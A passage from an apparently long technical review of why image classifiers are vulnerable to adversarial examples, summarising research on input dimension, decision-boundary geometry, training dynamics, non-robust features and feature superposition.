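Shafahi and colleagues avoided the problem of added detail by enlarging MNIST digits with copied pixels, which make the task no easier or harder. They trained networks on digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side, changing only the fully connected layer to fit each size. After ordinary training, the networks for large digits were much easier to fool. After adversarial training, the ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool a network doubled each time the side doubled, so the change per pixel stayed constant. The share of digits on which an attack succeeded also rose abruptly once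 the change passed a critical length.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that the limits of the best possible classifiers scale in the same way, and they suspect that their adversarially trained networks are close to those limits. The doubling alone does not establish that they are close, because a mediocre classifier that averages each block of copies would show it too. But the experiment does separate the effect of extra pixels from that of training. On these digits, more pixels made networks less stable only when ordinary training failed to exploit the copies. Stability recovered less completely on photographs. The most stable Food-30 network at every size was an adversarially trained ResNet50, but fooling it still took 5.6 times less mean squared error at 400×400 than at 64×64.

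### Keeping the pixels fixed

The opposite experiment would hold the number of pixels constant and vary the intrinsic dimension of the images. This is hard to do with photographs because more varied images are usually harder to classify. The closest comparison is Shafahi and colleagues' test of enlarged MNIST against CIFAR-10, in which the more varied images were much easier to attack at nearly the same d. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) concerns the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension and includes estimates of the intrinsic dimension of both datasets. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 work by Amsaleg and colleagues that links higher intrinsic dimension to greater vulnerability.

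Paiton and colleagues measured how many different directions reach the decision boundary within a short distance, which a single smallest distance cannot show. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that alters the network's answer. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. The table gives the network's accuracy when the attacker may use only the first direction or only the tenth.

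| ℓ2 length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st | Adversarial training, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25 in the tenth direction alone was enough to fool the ordinarily trained network on about nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly. The distance to the boundary continued to grow slowly up to the fiftieth direction. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the 50 directions, and in most cases the boundary was not much farther away than along the directions themselves. They conclude that errors near an image occupy large continuous regions, contrary to the early suggestion by Szegedy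 and colleagues that adversarial examples might form isolated pockets.

Finding 50 directions also means that the boundaries bend or consist of many pieces. If a boundary is flat, every direction at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten categories, an image has at most nine boundaries with other categories, so an exact search would find at most nine directions if every boundary were flat.

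Direct measurements suggest that the boundary's curvature depends on direction, which could reconcile this result with the evidence of Fawzi and colleagues that boundaries curve little. For 50 of the images, Paiton and colleagues measured how the boundary bends at the points reached along the first ten chosen directions. It bent both towards and away from the image, and much more strongly within those ten directions than within randomly chosen ones. A random change can therefore meet an almost flat boundary even though the boundary curves sharply along the directions an attacker would use. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and it affected both properties more than the choice of network design did.

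The measurements cover only part of the space around an image. Fifty directions are 1.6% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues also left out the random mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible brightness values. For the network with ordinary training, this excluded up to 60% of the mixtures in some subspaces. On MNIST, where most pixels are already pure black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits.

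### Inputs that a network accepts with confidence

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also studied many directions at once, but started from categories instead of images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that the network places in that category with a probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions, and fills so much of image space, that every image lies close to it. If so, an adversarial perturbation only has to move a picture of a dog a short distance to reach the set for cats.

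To sample the set, they chose a random brightness value for every coordinate, which produces coloured static. They then followed the gradient that raises the probability of the category, clipped values to between 0 and 1, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of points by two methods.

The participation ratio uses the variances v₁, …, v_d of the samples along their principal components:

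(v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²).

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. If a few variances are much larger than the rest, the ratio is small even though the samples vary slightly in every direction.

The nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. For points spread smoothly over a k-dimensional surface, the probability that μ exceeds m is m^(−k), so k can be estimated from how quickly that probability falls as m increases. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with k, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their large estimates as lower bounds.

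| Samples | Coordinates | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one category | 3,072 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Bedroom and similar photographs (LSUN) | 150,528 | About 20 | About 45 |
| Samples from CLIP | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | At least 3,450 |

The measurements on photographs support the idea that extra pixels add few dimensions to the data. The larger images have 49 times as many coordinates, but the participation ratio only doubles.

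CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so they used a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" and required the similarity score between image and text to reach 0.6. Photographs that match a vague description typically score about 0.3, and static scores about 0.25. As a control, they repeated the sampling with a string of meaningless letters instead of a description. The estimated dimension was statistically indistinguishable from the estimates for real descriptions, and in all cases the samples looked like noise.

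### From high dimension to short distances

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. Take a random k-dimensional ellipsoid and a random point in the d-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from the point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Along the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid is flat, moving within it cannot reduce the average squared difference of 1/6 between two random points. Along the other k directions, only the part beyond the radius remains. With d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, they found by simulation that the squared distance falls from about 500 for small k to about 50 when k = d.

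This fall depends on the size of the ellipsoid as well as its dimension. The centre of the cube is only 27.7 from its corners, so radii between 6 and 30 are very large. With k = d but radii of 0.1, the formula gives a squared distance of 507, only slightly less than the 512 between two random points.

They then tested the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension. The squared distance from static to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600. Some samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, these included deer, dogs and horses, for which the participation ratios were 80, 133 and 140. They found similar trends in a smaller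 group of ImageNet networks.

### What the dimension estimates measure

A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if one image inside the cube has a probability above 0.9, all images close enough to it do too. The accepted set is therefore 3,072-dimensional for every CIFAR-10 network that gives any image inside the cube a probability above 0.9, including the most robust networks. The set of images that people recognise as a cat is also 3,072-dimensional, because a photograph of a cat is still recognisable after a slight independent change to each of its 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio and the nearest-neighbour method describe how a particular collection of samples is spread, not the dimension of the set in this sense.

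That spread depends on the sampling method. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network often gives photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, so most photographs of cats also belong to its accepted set for cats. Sampling the set with photographs would give a participation ratio of about 10, while starting from static gives 3,060. The comparison in the table is therefore partly between two sampling methods.

The random noise that the search starts from could produce the large participation ratios by itself. For N samples of random noise in d dimensions, the participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/N). With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and about 131,000 for images with 150,528 coordinates. Salvatore and colleagues found about 3,060 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet50. They also report that samples from ordinary networks are effectively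 white noise. The search stops so soon that the samples stay as spread out as their starting points.

A set with a high participation ratio can still have a small volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with half the side length of the full cube has the same ratio but only 10^-925 of the volume. An image can't have a probability above 0.9 for two categories at once, so the ten accepted sets do not overlap and cannot each fill most of image space. Because of concentration of measure, a set can be close to almost every point without having much volume.

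These objections don't affect the measured distances. A very small change to almost any image of static makes an ordinary network confidently assign it to whichever category the researchers choose, while robust networks require a much larger change. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement starting from photographs, with trucks as the target category, and found distances that were slightly shorter than those from static but closely correlated with them. These distances measure instability directly. The participation ratio may add little as an explanation, because a search that stops sooner leaves more of the original noise in the samples, which raises the ratio.

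The correlation between networks also has complications. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, so images that reach a threshold of 0.9 are unusually extreme for them but not for ordinary networks. The researchers sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly for the more robust networks, and this may itself have altered the spread of the samples. Robustness can also improve considerably while the participation ratio stays high. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to the value for a network with a robust accuracy of zero.

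## What does training contribute to instability?

Pal and colleagues proved that a stable classifier can exist if the classes are localised and far enough apart. If a stable classifier exists for photographs, we need to explain why training produces an unstable one. Training selects a network by its loss on the training examples, and very many networks have almost the same loss.

### Many networks fit the same examples

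The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the network's p parameters. Gradient descent lowers the loss and slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero. Such a point is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss curves downwards in some directions, the point is a saddle, and descent can continue. Saddles should far outnumber minima when there are many dimensions. If the loss were equally likely to curve upwards or downwards in each of 1,000 directions, independently of the others, the probability of it curving upwards in all of them would be about 10^-301. The curvatures of a real network are not independent, so this only roughly explains why descent rarely gets stuck at a high loss.

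Good solutions also form large connected regions. If a network returns one score, fitting N examples exactly imposes N equations on its p parameters, which generally leaves a surface of solutions with p − N dimensions. With ten million parameters and 50,000 examples, the parameters can move in over 9.9 million directions, at least locally, without changing any score on the training set. Researchers have joined separately trained networks by curved paths along which the loss stays low. Networks in the same region agree on the training examples, but they can respond differently to altered inputs.

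### Stable and unstable networks with equal accuracy

Two theorems make this precise for specially constructed data. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves the first. On some tasks, constructed for the proof along with their data distributions, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, although a stable and accurate network of another size exists. If the training and test sets are large enough relative to the network, it makes an error within an arbitrarily small distance ε of a chosen number of the data points. The same change to at most two coordinates produces all these errors.

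This theorem covers every setting of the parameters, so it concerns the size of the network rather than the solution that training finds. It also holds in two dimensions, so the instability doesn't depend on high dimension. For the other network, it guarantees stability only for changes of up to (Cn)^(−4) per coordinate, where C is a constant and n is the size of the larger data set divided by the allowed probability of failure. With 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, n is a million and the limit is 10^(−24), ignoring C.

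The second theorem is closer to the question of training. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct a stable and an unstable network with the same architecture, both with zero error on the training and test data. The parameters of the two networks can differ by as little as one likes. The theorem assumes that

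- the first hidden layer has at least 2d neurons, with ReLU or a similar activation function;
- the last layer outputs only 0 or 1, depending on the sign of a score;
- the loss is zero only when that output equals the label;
- points from different classes are at least a fixed distance apart;
- the data come from a specially constructed family of distributions.

With ReLU, the score of the unstable network is

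−( max(0, |x₁| − 1/√d) + … + max(0, |x_d| − 1/√d) ).

The score is zero inside a cube that extends 1/√d from the centre along each axis, and negative outside it. The network outputs 1 for scores of zero and above, so it outputs 1 for a data point at a corner of the cube. A small random change keeps that point inside the cube only if each of its d coordinates moves inwards or does not change, which has a probability of 2^(−d). The theorem gives the same probability, and the instability affects nearly half of the data. With a probability above 99.9%, at least 4,800 points in a sample of 10,000 are unstable. A slightly larger cube would leave room around these points and still exclude the other class.

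The two networks are close partly because of how their parameters are scaled. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a tiny positive number shrinks the difference between the two sets of parameters and makes the score's Lipschitz constant as small as one likes, without changing the score's sign. A penalty on large weights therefore cannot remove this instability.

Almost any small random change flips the unstable network's answer on the affected points, whereas trained image classifiers withstand random changes well. The construction also uses a loss that depends only on the final 0 or 1. The logistic loss, which is common in practice, depends on the score before the threshold, so it would penalise the unstable network for giving correctly classified points a score of exactly zero. Bastounis and colleagues note that adversarial training could in principle detect the problem,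 but that checking every small change may be infeasible when d is large. The theorem proves that zero error does not guarantee stability, but we need results about gradient descent to explain why trained networks are so often unstable.

### Directions that the data leave free

If the training data occupy only some of the available dimensions, gradient descent may not adjust the weights in the rest. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked this out for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

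N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m·max(0, w_m·x).

In this setup, training changes only the vectors w, and the output weights u stay fixed at ±1/√m. The gradient of the loss on a training input x_j with respect to any w is a multiple of x_j, so every training step adds to w a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so does the step, and the part of w in the other d − k directions keeps its random starting value.

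Standard initialisation gives each coordinate of w a variance of 1/d, so the untrained part has a squared length of about (d − k)/d. Let a be the share of neurons that are active at an input in the subspace. With a probability of at least 1 − exp(−(d − k)/16), the length of the score's gradient in the untrained directions is at least

√(a(d − k)/(2d)).

Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 216 principal components for CIFAR-10 and 153 for MNIST. For k = 216, d = 3,072 and a = 1/2, the bound is 0.48. If the gradient stayed constant, a change of length 2 would reduce a score of 1 to zero. For comparison, an input with coordinates of order 1 has a length of about 55. The change would be at right angles to every training example, so it would not bring the input closer to the other class.

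Neurons can switch on or off as the input changes, so a large gradient at one point does not prove that the answer flips. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a specific change to the input. If the input has a positive score, they add the untrained parts of all the w vectors with negative output weights and subtract those with positive output weights. Each untrained part's overlap with itself is about (d − k)/d, while its total overlap with the others is typically √(m(d − k))/d. When d − k is much larger than m, the change therefore raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers that of every neuron with a positive one. The direction is the same for every input, apart from its sign.

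The second theorem has large constants. It requires d − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), so for d = 3,072 and k = 216 it applies to networks with at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have output weights of the useful sign, the bound on the change is about 47 times the score. When the score is 1, that is not much shorter than the input. At d = 150,528, the theorem allows about 200 neurons, and the same bound is about 12% of the input's length.

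Two possible remedies follow from this argument. Smaller starting weights leave a smaller untrained part, and an ℓ2 penalty on the weights multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights increased the length of the change needed to fool the network for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the 32 dimensions, but hardly affected it for attacks within them.

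With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the penalty takes about 87,000 steps to shrink the gradient in the untrained directions to at most 1/√3,072, or 0.018. This is roughly 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, a long but not unusual training run. Practitioners often use such a penalty, and the resulting networks are still unstable, so leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Real photographs also do not lie exactly in a subspace. The last 5% of the variance in CIFAR-10 is spread over the remaining 2,856 directions, and training does adjust the weights there.

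### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training actively uses the extra directions. They start from the idea that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

Their simplest example is a flat horizontal sheet inside a three-dimensional box, with red and blue training points arranged on the sheet like the squares of a chessboard. The trained network's decision boundary ran nearly parallel to the sheet and very close to it, dipping just below the red points and rising just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colours with vertical walls as one might expect. A red point was therefore only a tiny vertical distance from the boundary, even though it was far from the nearest blue point.

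Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, it bends to pass on the correct side of each group of examples. A steep gradient at right angles to the manifold makes the second phase easier, since shallow dimples then produce confident answers, but it also makes adversarial perturbations short. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to a ResNet50's boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. The distance was already small at the start, which is consistent with the theorems about random networks.

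To test the idea on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, which compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing each number moves the reconstruction in one direction, and these k directions gave them a flat local approximation of the manifold. They measured how much of an attack's effect came from its component along these directions, and how much larger an attack had to be when restricted to them.

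| Images | d | k | Share of effect along the manifold | Share for a random direction (k/d) | Length of manifold-only attack ÷ unrestricted attack | Ratio for a random direction (√(d/k)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 8% | 2.0% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4% | 4.2% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 2% | 2.4% | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to the remaining directions were only 1–3% longer than unrestricted ones. Changes along the manifold also looked meaningful. For instance, one attack on a handwritten 8 changed pixels in a way that would open its two loops to make a 2.

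The comparison with a random direction weakens the evidence that networks are especially sensitive off the manifold. A random gradient would lie almost entirely off the manifold, because most directions do. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results are close to this baseline, and the MNIST network's gradient lay more along the manifold than a random one would. Equal sensitivity in all directions still needs explaining, however, because a network insensitive to the directions in which images hardly vary could be much more stable.

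The approximation is also coarse. By Shamir and colleagues' figures, the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9 from the originals, about 26 times the length of an unrestricted attack. The directions were therefore measured on a surface some distance from the image under attack.

### A preference for shared weights

Gradient descent can reach an unstable network even without untrained directions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) constructed a stable network for a certain kind of data and proved that gradient descent does not find it. The inputs form c clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, so the clusters are far apart.

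The stable network has one neuron for each cluster. The neuron for centre μ computes max(0, 4μ·x/d − 2), and its output weight is the cluster's label. The neuron outputs 2 at its own cluster's centre and 0 at the other centres, where μ·x/d is close to zero and the −2 keeps the neuron off. Only one neuron is active near a typical input, so the gradient has a length of only 4/√d. Frei and colleagues prove that for almost every input, no change shorter than √d/8 alters this network's answer.

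A linear classifier can separate the same data with the score w·x, where w is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. This score is about 1 or −1 for every cluster. Since w is the sum of c nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1/√d, its length is about √(c/d), and a change of length about √(d/c) can flip the answer. With d = 150,528 and c = 300 clusters, that length is about 22, or 6% of the length of an input. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and there is no noise, the stable network's answer stays the same for changes of length up to √d/2, or 194.

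Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer behave like the linear classifier in this respect. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with very small steps moves towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared parameters while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. All such solutions generalise well, but if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, all can be fooled by a change of length √(d/c), up to a constant factor.

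A rough calculation shows why keeping parameters small leads to this result. We can measure parameter size as half the sum of the squares of all the neurons' input and output weights, after rescaling each neuron's weights to minimise this total without changing what the neuron computes. For the 300-cluster example without noise, the stable network has a total of about 600, or about 300 if we first halve its output weights so that its scores are 1 instead of 2. The total is large mostly because each neuron must have a large constant term to stay off when the input is from another cluster. Two neurons, one shared by all the positive clusters and the other by all the negative ones, can give the required scores with a total of 0.06. Keeping parameters small therefore favours the shared neurons, which make the score of every input sensitive to changes in the directions of all 300 clusters.

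The harmful direction in this result is the sum of the labelled centres, so it is the same for every input and every network trained on such data. This could explain why some perturbations transfer between networks. Unlike the argument of Melamed and colleagues, the result does not depend on the starting weights or on directions that the data leave out. However, its assumptions are demanding. At d = 150,528 and with exactly perpendicular centres, they allow about 300 clusters if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d, but not even two if the standard deviation is 1. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and photographs may not form such clusters.

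### Many weak patterns against one reliable one

In the clustered data, an accurate classifier can also be stable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which accuracy and stability conflict even with unlimited data. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label.

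If η = 2/√d and d = 3,072, each weak feature has a mean only 0.036 from zero and predicts the label correctly 51.4% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√d, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore correct with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, which is higher than the reliable feature's accuracy.

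If an attacker changes every feature by 4/√d, which is 0.072 at this d, the mean of each weak feature moves from 2/√d on the correct side of zero to 2/√d on the wrong side. The accuracy of the average falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%, while the reliable feature keeps its sign.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Accuracy after a change of 4/√d per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% |
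| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Most accurate combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |

No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, the weak features look like those of the other class, while the reliable feature usually still matches the true label. When it does, the input looks just like an unchanged member of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Those members make up 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier with an overall error rate of 1% must label at least 80% of them correctly. It then mislabels at least 80% of the attacked inputs that resemble them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

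The linear account requires fragile weights spread over many coordinates, and the model offers a reason why training might produce them. The difference between the classes in each coordinate shrinks as 1/√d, so the change needed to reverse it shrinks too. Ordinary training uses these weak features because they improve accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if η is at least 4/√d, twice the value used above, a support vector machine reaches over 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training leads it to rely on the reliable feature.

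Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training gave them none. Adding weakly correlated pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy and lowered its stability. In the constructed task, no classifier is both very accurate and stable. Human vision suggests that a classifier of photographs can be both, but they point out that a network might still use fragile patterns when better ones exist.

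### Stability can take more data

Even when a stable and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding one that is only accurate. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, which proves this. A variant of the weak-feature model shows how this can happen.

Suppose there are 3,072 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The best weights are all equal. A simple learning method estimates the weights by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results. An attacker can change each feature by 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the class means.

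| Training examples | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 98% | About 1% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | About 21% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | About 93% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With one training example, the noise makes the average absolute weight about four times as large as it should be. The contributions of this noise mostly cancel in an ordinary input, so accuracy hardly suffers, but under attack they all add up. Stability requires more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples, where ε is the limit on the change to each feature and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy if σ² grows no faster than √d, where d is the number of features, but if σ² grows that fast, the number of examples needed for stability also grows as √d. More data removes the fragile weights in this model because they come from sampling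 noise. It does not help in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the fragile features do predict the label.

### Training on the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether image classifiers use predictive but fragile patterns. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst small change to each input. Useful features that are not robust are called non-robust features.

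This definition is so broad that it includes the score of any accurate but unstable classifier, since that score correlates with the label and loses the correlation under attack. The existence of useful non-robust features therefore follows from instability and cannot explain it. The support for their account comes from the experiments.

In one experiment, researchers chose a new category for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category, and labelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

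When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was about 63%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every image of a given category the same wrong target, so a network that learned the visible shapes would consistently label dogs as something else. The accuracy was still about 44%, so the network had relied more on the small alterations than on the visible content. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. Two networks trained on similar photographs would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

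In a second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They replaced each training image with an unrelated image, altered until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and considerably more stable than one trained on the original photographs. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network had good accuracy but almost no stability.

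### Predictive patterns or accidents of one network?

Shamir and colleagues offer another possible explanation of the mislabelled-data result, based on their dimpled boundary. Suppose the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, and the network classifies everything above it as a cat. An attack moves the cats down through the boundary and the dogs up through it, and the experimenters label the moved cats as dogs and the moved dogs as cats. To fit these examples, a second network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. That boundary can end up almost where the first one was, so the second network classifies the original images correctly.

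In this picture, all the original images are at the same height, so height does not indicate their category. The experiment alone does not show whether the perturbations contain patterns that are predictive in photographs or only information about the first network's boundary. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with a different architecture could learn from their other constructed data sets, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode the original network's weights. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible but leave the transfer of perturbations between networks as an open problem.

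Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that instability can have other causes, and cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call examples of this kind adversarial bugs and propose detecting them by training four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They attribute an attack to features of the data if the altered image changes the average output of these networks about as much as a real change of category would, and to a bug in the attacked network if the average hardly changes.

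They checked this distinction by transforming both kinds of adversarial example with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made not to fool other networks kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original image's label.

On CIFAR-10, a sizeable fraction of the successful attacks with very small changes were bugs, while most attacks with larger changes exploited features shared by the other networks. This fits a mixture of the mechanisms proposed above. The untrained weights in Melamed and colleagues' argument are random and differ between training runs, so perturbations that exploit them should rarely transfer to other networks. Perturbations that exploit the weak patterns described by Tsipras and colleagues, or the shared direction described by Frei and colleagues,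 should transfer well.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment meant to remove non-robust features. Ordinary training on the modified images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% under changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the modified images still contained non-robust features, which they consider the reason for the gap.

Their measure counts any weakness shared by all five networks as a feature of the data, but the networks also share a design and a training method, which could cause the weakness instead. Frei and colleagues' theorem describes a case in which gradient descent gives every network the same weakness even though a stable network could classify the same data.

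## Does storing more features than dimensions cause instability?

A network's layers, like its input, can be high-dimensional. Each layer outputs a list of m numbers, called activations, and the later layers work only from that list. If a network must track more than m properties of an image, some of them must share dimensions. Small changes to many properties at once can then add up to a large error in how the network reads one of them. Several researchers propose this as a cause of instability. Others start from the related fact that a classifier reduces thousands of input values to a few numbers, and may ignore much of what distinguishes one category from another.

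### Features that overlap

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the network represents by a direction in the space of activations. Let v₁, …, v_k be the directions of k features, each with length 1, and let a_i be the strength of feature i in a given input. The activations are then

h = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k.

A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto v_j, which gives

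v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i·v_j).

The sum is the interference, the false signal that the other features add to the reading. At most m directions can be perpendicular to each other, so some features must interfere if k is greater than m. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions while keeping their values recoverable.

The interference stays small on ordinary inputs for two reasons. When m is large, there are many nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap v_i·v_j can be small. Most features are also sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs, so few terms of the sum are nonzero.

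*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one dimension but point in opposite directions, so the activation is h = a₁ − a₂. One ReLU recovers the first feature as max(0, h), and another recovers the second as max(0, −h). Both values are exact unless the two features occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. In another example, three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only one is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are equally strong, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features. The network therefore depends on certain combinations being rare, and an attacker can try to produce them.

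Superposition is probably common. For example, a ResNet-18 classifier for ImageNet computes 1,000 category scores from 512 activations (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

### How far overlaps can add up

Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that h = Wa, where a is the list of feature strengths. The reading of feature j is v_j·Wa. Its gradient with respect to a is Wᵀv_j, the list of overlaps between v_j and every feature direction, including itself. An ℓ2 change of size ε in the feature strengths therefore changes the reading by at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of that list.

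Suppose the k directions are spread evenly over the m dimensions, in the sense that WWᵀ = (k/m)·I, where I is the identity matrix. The squared length of the gradient is then

v_jᵀ WWᵀ v_j = k/m,

and the largest shift is

ε√(k/m).

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, a change of length ε in the feature values can move the reading of feature j by up to 2.24ε, compared with ε if the features were perpendicular. Feature j itself contributes 1 to the gradient's squared length of 5, and the other 99 features contribute 4 in total, so a typical overlap is only about 0.2. A random change of length ε would typically move the reading by 0.22ε, a tenth as much as the worst-case change.

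When there are more features than dimensions, some features must overlap. Shi and colleagues give the standard result that the squared overlaps between k unit directions in m dimensions add up to at least k(k − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. Spreading the directions evenly reaches this minimum. Uneven arrangements reduce the overlap for some features but increase it for others.

A factor of 2.24 is small compared with the factors of √d in the linear account, which reach 55 for a 32×32 colour image. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. As with any product of layer norms, it compounds fully only if the most sensitive direction of each layer lines up with that of the next. The attacker can also change only the pixels directly, so the earlier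 layers determine which changes in the features are possible.

### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues first tested the link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and tries to rebuild it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

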